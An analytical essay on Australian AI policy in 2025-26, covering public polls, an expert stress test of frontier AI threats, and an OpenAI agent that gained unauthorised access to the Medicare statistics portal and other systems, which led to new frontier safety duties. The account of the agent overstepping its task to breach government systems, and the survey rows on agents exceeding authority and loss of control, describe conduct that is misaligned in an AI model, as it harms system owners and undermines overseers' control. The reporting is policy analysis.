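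The University of Queensland's survey of 933 Australians also asked them to choose whether they worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, and 74% chose too little, while 26% chose too much. About nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, concluded that mistrust holds back adoption more than regulation does. If so, the Productivity Commission's advice to avoid new rules, which was meant to protect growth, could reduce it.

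The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. When asked what stopped people using AI, 57% of Noetel's respondents cited privacy and 32% cited distrust of AI companies. Yet Macdonald cites another survey in which 58% of Australians over 14 had used an AI tool in the previous month, so many people evidently use systems they do not trust. The polls show that few Australians fear over-regulation, but they cannot show whether a new law would prevent harm or lead people to use AI more.

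### The scrapped expert body

Information Age reported that Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, greeted the announcement of the AI Safety Institute with "Bravo!" A week later, he told the Science Media Centre that the Plan lacked ambition in both public investment and regulation. He compared AI to social media, which governments began to regulate only after it had harmed many young people. He also asked why technology companies should regulate themselves when drug companies may not.

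Walsh had served on an interim expert panel that advised the government, and a permanent advisory body was supposed to follow. Officials chose 12 nominees from 275 applicants. The government then abandoned the body after a 15-month search for members, according to *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026). The industry department said it would rely on the new institute, "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations". A spokesperson for Ayres called this "a more dynamic and responsible approach", Startup Daily reported.

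That defence has some merit, since an institute with technical staff can test models, which a part-time committee cannot do. But the advisory body would have given outsiders a permanent role, and the institute does not. The government did later hire at least one critic. Paul Salmon, the institute's head of safety science research, had called the move away from comprehensive risk controls "disappointing" when the Plan came out.

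### Duties on frontier developers

AI safety advocates had campaigned for the institute and welcomed it, but they still wanted action on the companies that build the most capable models. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), spokesperson Greg Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft. He objected that no regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. An Australian business that rents such a model cannot inspect or change how the developer trained it. Sadler compared making that business responsible for those risks to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

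Sadler also works for Good Ancestors, a charity that studies long-term risks. Its 2025 cybersecurity submission, *Horizon 2*, proposed an AI Act that would require leading developers to publish their safety frameworks and detailed scorecards for each model. Noetel wanted mandatory safety tests for frontier systems, independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These duties would apply to far fewer companies than the 2024 guardrails, and most of them would not help the rejected job applicant.

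The main Australian evidence for this position is Good Ancestors' "AI Legislation Stress Test", published in August 2025. The charity asked 64 specialists in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law to assess five threats. For each, they judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be.

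| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely | High impact if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that fail at their task or invent results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of freely downloadable models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Models that give people dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of human control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

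"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%. The threshold for moderate harm was nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in economic costs, which a single serious cyberattack could exceed. The threshold for high impact was 41 deaths, 81 casualties or A$200 million. The experts considered loss of control the least likely threat but potentially the worst, and 54% thought it would be catastrophic, with more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs.

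The agreement that measures are inadequate is striking, but 64 people chosen by an organisation that campaigns for an AI Act do not represent all experts. They also answered before the government announced the institute. Their forecasts cannot show that an Australian law would reduce the danger. Most frontier developers are overseas, and Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who were critical of the Plan, thought Australia had limited influence over those developers.

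*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, a Strategist article by the report's writers, nevertheless presents developers as the best place to intervene, calling them "the chokepoint for many of these threats". A safeguard built into a model protects everyone who uses it, while a rule for deployers has to work separately in each business.

In the Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources assigned the most extreme AI risks to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. Home Affairs was already coordinating a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, and the government intended to use its general crisis framework for a major AI incident. None of these arrangements required a developer to test a model before releasing it in Australia.

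## What the events of 2026 showed

The government began to change its approach in July 2026, seven months after it released the Plan. At first the new rules were mostly about data centres and copyright. Binding safety duties for AI developers came in November, after an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) broke into a government website.

### The July standards

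In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese (2026) announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. The prime minister promised a "clear, consistent and mandatory" framework, with legislation going to Parliament early in 2027. Large new data centres would have to underwrite their own power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. The law would also give Australian writers, musicians and journalists control over whether AI companies use their work, and at what price.

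On the same day, the Prime Minister set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to coordinate the design of the standards. He said the government had until then responded "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". Ministers had presented much the same approach as a strength of the Plan. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* and law firm Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026) both treated the speech as a major change. Labor had been divided over AI rules for some time, and in 2025 Australians for AI Safety had described the government as split on them.

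The change was much smaller for safety than for infrastructure. Prime Minister Albanese's accompanying media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, described a framework for "large data centres and AI training" and mentioned safety only in passing. Albanese also said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether.

A week later six ministers published a separate list of safety priorities. Rowland and colleagues promised to:

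- legislate a Digital Duty of Care, which would require AI companies to build safety into their products and act on potential harms in advance;
- consult on a second round of privacy reforms;
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions;
- examine options in consumer law for risks such as surveillance pricing, where a shop uses personal data to set prices, and AI agents that buy things for people;
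- develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Fraser (2026), a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy but criticised the priorities for lacking coherence. The list supports his criticism, since only the duty of care came with a promise to legislate, and it was already part of the reform backlog that scholars complained about when the Plan came out. The ministers wrote that the priorities would "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts".

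### The Medicare portal breach

The government did not yet know that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review that followed, OpenAI had not released the model, which was working on an internet research task. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agent also accessed three other systems.

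OpenAI found out about the breach in August and told the government in mid-September. It emailed a generic inbox that staff check only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and its slow response.

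The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese called the privacy consequences "minor" and said there was a clear indication that the agent had obtained no personal details. The breach was more important as a warning, because an Australian agency had been exposed to a model that nobody in Australia had bought, installed or used, which left no local deployer for a regulator to pursue.

A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August with members from both sides of politics, took up the incident. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told it that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports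 that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A senator was concerned that the government had vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026).

### The review and the November duties

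PM&C led a rapid review of the incident with the cybersecurity agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, whose portal the agent had breached. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny sets out three that bear on the law:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including "misaligned behaviour", meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended.
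- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both. The offence would apply to a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

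Accepting a recommendation to consider something commits the government to very little. The government also withheld the review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders cannot check that. Pearlman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* that the breach had exposed gaps in those defences.

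Albanese made firmer promises the same day. The Australian Standards for AI would now include safety duties for frontier AI companies, which would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
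6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese said the penalties would be significant but gave no amounts. The duties would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story. The government's definition of frontier AI leaves unclear whether the duties would apply to a company whose model is a few months behind the best.

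None of this is law yet. In *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, Mills (2026) expects legislation in early 2027, despite a headline announcing that Australia had already legislated. The main development since then is the parliamentary committee's final report in late November, which made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so.

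Some people who responded to the November announcement wanted more detail or tougher penalties. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would have the skills to test models and investigate incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" he said. The question is reasonable, given the institute's modest budget. Toby Walsh, the AI professor who had criticised the Plan, wanted the leaders of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt. Industry was more relaxed about the committee's report. Several technology executives called its recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*.

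AI safety advocates got more of what they had asked for than any other group. They had wanted published safety frameworks, independent checks and incident reports, and the six duties include all three. The duties do not include whistleblower protection, although Recommendation 4 might lead to it. Digital rights campaigners gained less. Electronic Frontiers Australia had wanted European-style preventive rules, but the November duties would apply such rules to only a handful of developers.

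### Whether existing law covered the breach

The Plan's supporters argue that most AI harms are already unlawful, and hacking seems a clear example because computer crime laws do not depend on the tool used. But ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law. *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) presents the case of some AI experts who thought existing law was enough to prosecute. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

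The likely obstacle to prosecution is proving intent. Under the federal Criminal Code, accessing restricted data without authority is an offence if the person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says the incident was unintentional, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent within the company. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this problem in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

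The rejected job applicant has a similar problem, because a claim under the Fair Work Act depends on the employer's reasons. In both cases the law nominally covers the conduct, but liability depends on the state of mind of a person who may not have made the decision. The industry department had identified this weakness in 2024. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid it by basing liability on whether the company took reasonable steps.

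Supporters of the Plan can reply that the arrangement worked as intended. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had promised in the Plan to "introduce targeted laws where needed", and the government found a gap and proposed to fill it. But the Plan expected regulators to find gaps and report them to the institute, whereas in this case OpenAI's email started the process and the prime minister's department took charge of it.

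The breach is also a single incident in one area of law, so it does not undermine Treasury's finding that consumer law mostly suits AI products, or the medicines regulator's similar finding about medical devices. Better AI law would not have fixed weak government websites either. In October, agencies took several sites offline for urgent patching after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language.

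### Enforcement without a duty to report

Enforcement after the event can work when the conduct is public, as in the case against Trivago, the hotel comparison site. Anyone could see Trivago's advertisements, so the consumer regulator could investigate without the company's help. By contrast, the government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI almost three months after it happened, and until then regulators could not have acted on it under any law, existing or new.

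This is the critics' strongest point, and OpenAI has partly conceded it by supporting mandatory reporting. But a reporting duty would have shortened the three-month delay by only a few weeks, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI did not notice until August. Noticing sooner would have required better monitoring of its own models, so the duty to maintain security controls during development may matter more than the duty to report.

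The government also has to be ready to receive reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to show delays in Canberra as well. A legal reporting deadline for companies would achieve little if nobody monitored the inbox their reports went to.

Recommendation 4 would protect companies that come forward, but Recommendation 8 could expose them to prosecution for the incident they disclose. A company that fears criminal charges has a reason to investigate less and write less down. The legislation could deal with this by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident, but the government has not said how it will balance the two recommendations.

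### Investment and public trust

In July Albanese echoed the Productivity Commission's argument, warning that too much legislation could drive investment away. In the same speech he argued that mandatory standards would attract investors to Australia by giving them clarity and faster approvals. By November he was calling public acceptance of AI, or "social licence", "absolutely critical".

These positions are compatible if the type of rule matters more than whether it is binding. The data centre obligations are expensive because companies will have to pay for new power generation, yet the government still expects investors to accept them. The same companies seem unlikely to stay away because they had to publish a safety framework or report a hacking incident. OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre on the edge of Sydney and has supported mandatory reporting.

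That is only weak evidence about investment, because a company in the middle of an embarrassing inquiry has good reason to sound cooperative. The duties are not in force, and the penalties are unknown. The duties also do not test the commission's main concern, that rules for AI would slow its adoption across the economy, because a bank or clinic that uses a frontier model would have no new duties under the November announcement.

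The evidence on trust is just as limited. The Straits Times described a local backlash against AI companies over their ethics, their energy use and the possible weakening of copyright law. The safety duties address only some of these concerns. An independent evaluation of OpenAI's models will not reassure a resident who objects to a data centre next door. The breach did show that an incident at one company can make AI a national political issue. This harms the whole industry, and the commission's estimate of gains from AI did not include that harm.

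### The November duties and the 2024 guardrails

The government has not revived the guardrails it dropped. The two sets of rules overlap on testing and risk management, but they apply to different organisations and would protect people against different harms.

| | Mandatory guardrails (proposed in 2024) | Frontier AI duties (announced in November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
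| Main concerns | Rights, health, safety, access to services, and wider social and economic harm | Serious safety and security risks from the most capable models |
| When duties apply | Mostly before release, with monitoring afterwards | Throughout development and deployment, with rapid notice after an incident |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment before release and periodically afterwards | Independent evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
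| Sharing of information | With others in the supply chain; some training runs disclosed to government | Incidents reported to government; safety frameworks published |
| Rights for people affected | Notice that AI is in use, and a way to contest the outcome | None announced |
| Enforcement | Undecided, with three options | A new regulator with "significant" penalties |

The November duties are better suited to an incident like the Medicare breach. OpenAI had not released the model, so a conformity assessment before release might have come too late. The 2024 duties to secure systems and manage risks could have applied earlier, but the November duties explicitly cover development and add a direct line of communication with the government. They also partly answer the objection that Australia has little influence over foreign developers, because a company that wants Australian customers or data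 centres would have to accept the duties wherever it trains its models.

Very little has changed for most other uses of AI. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants is a deployer, and the November duties do not apply to it unless it also builds frontier models. The same is true of the small supplier that made the ranking tool. Both must still comply with discrimination, workplace and privacy law. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), which responded to an earlier Senate inquiry, confirmed that "established laws" would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

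The July priorities would do little for the 57-year-old applicant whom the software rejected. The framework for automated decisions covers federal agencies, so it would help her only if she had applied to one. Safety at work is a subject for discussion at the forum. Privacy law may give her some help. From 10 December 2026, amendments that Parliament passed in 2024 will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. She could then learn that the employer uses such software, but she would not have the scores she needs to prove that it discriminates by age.
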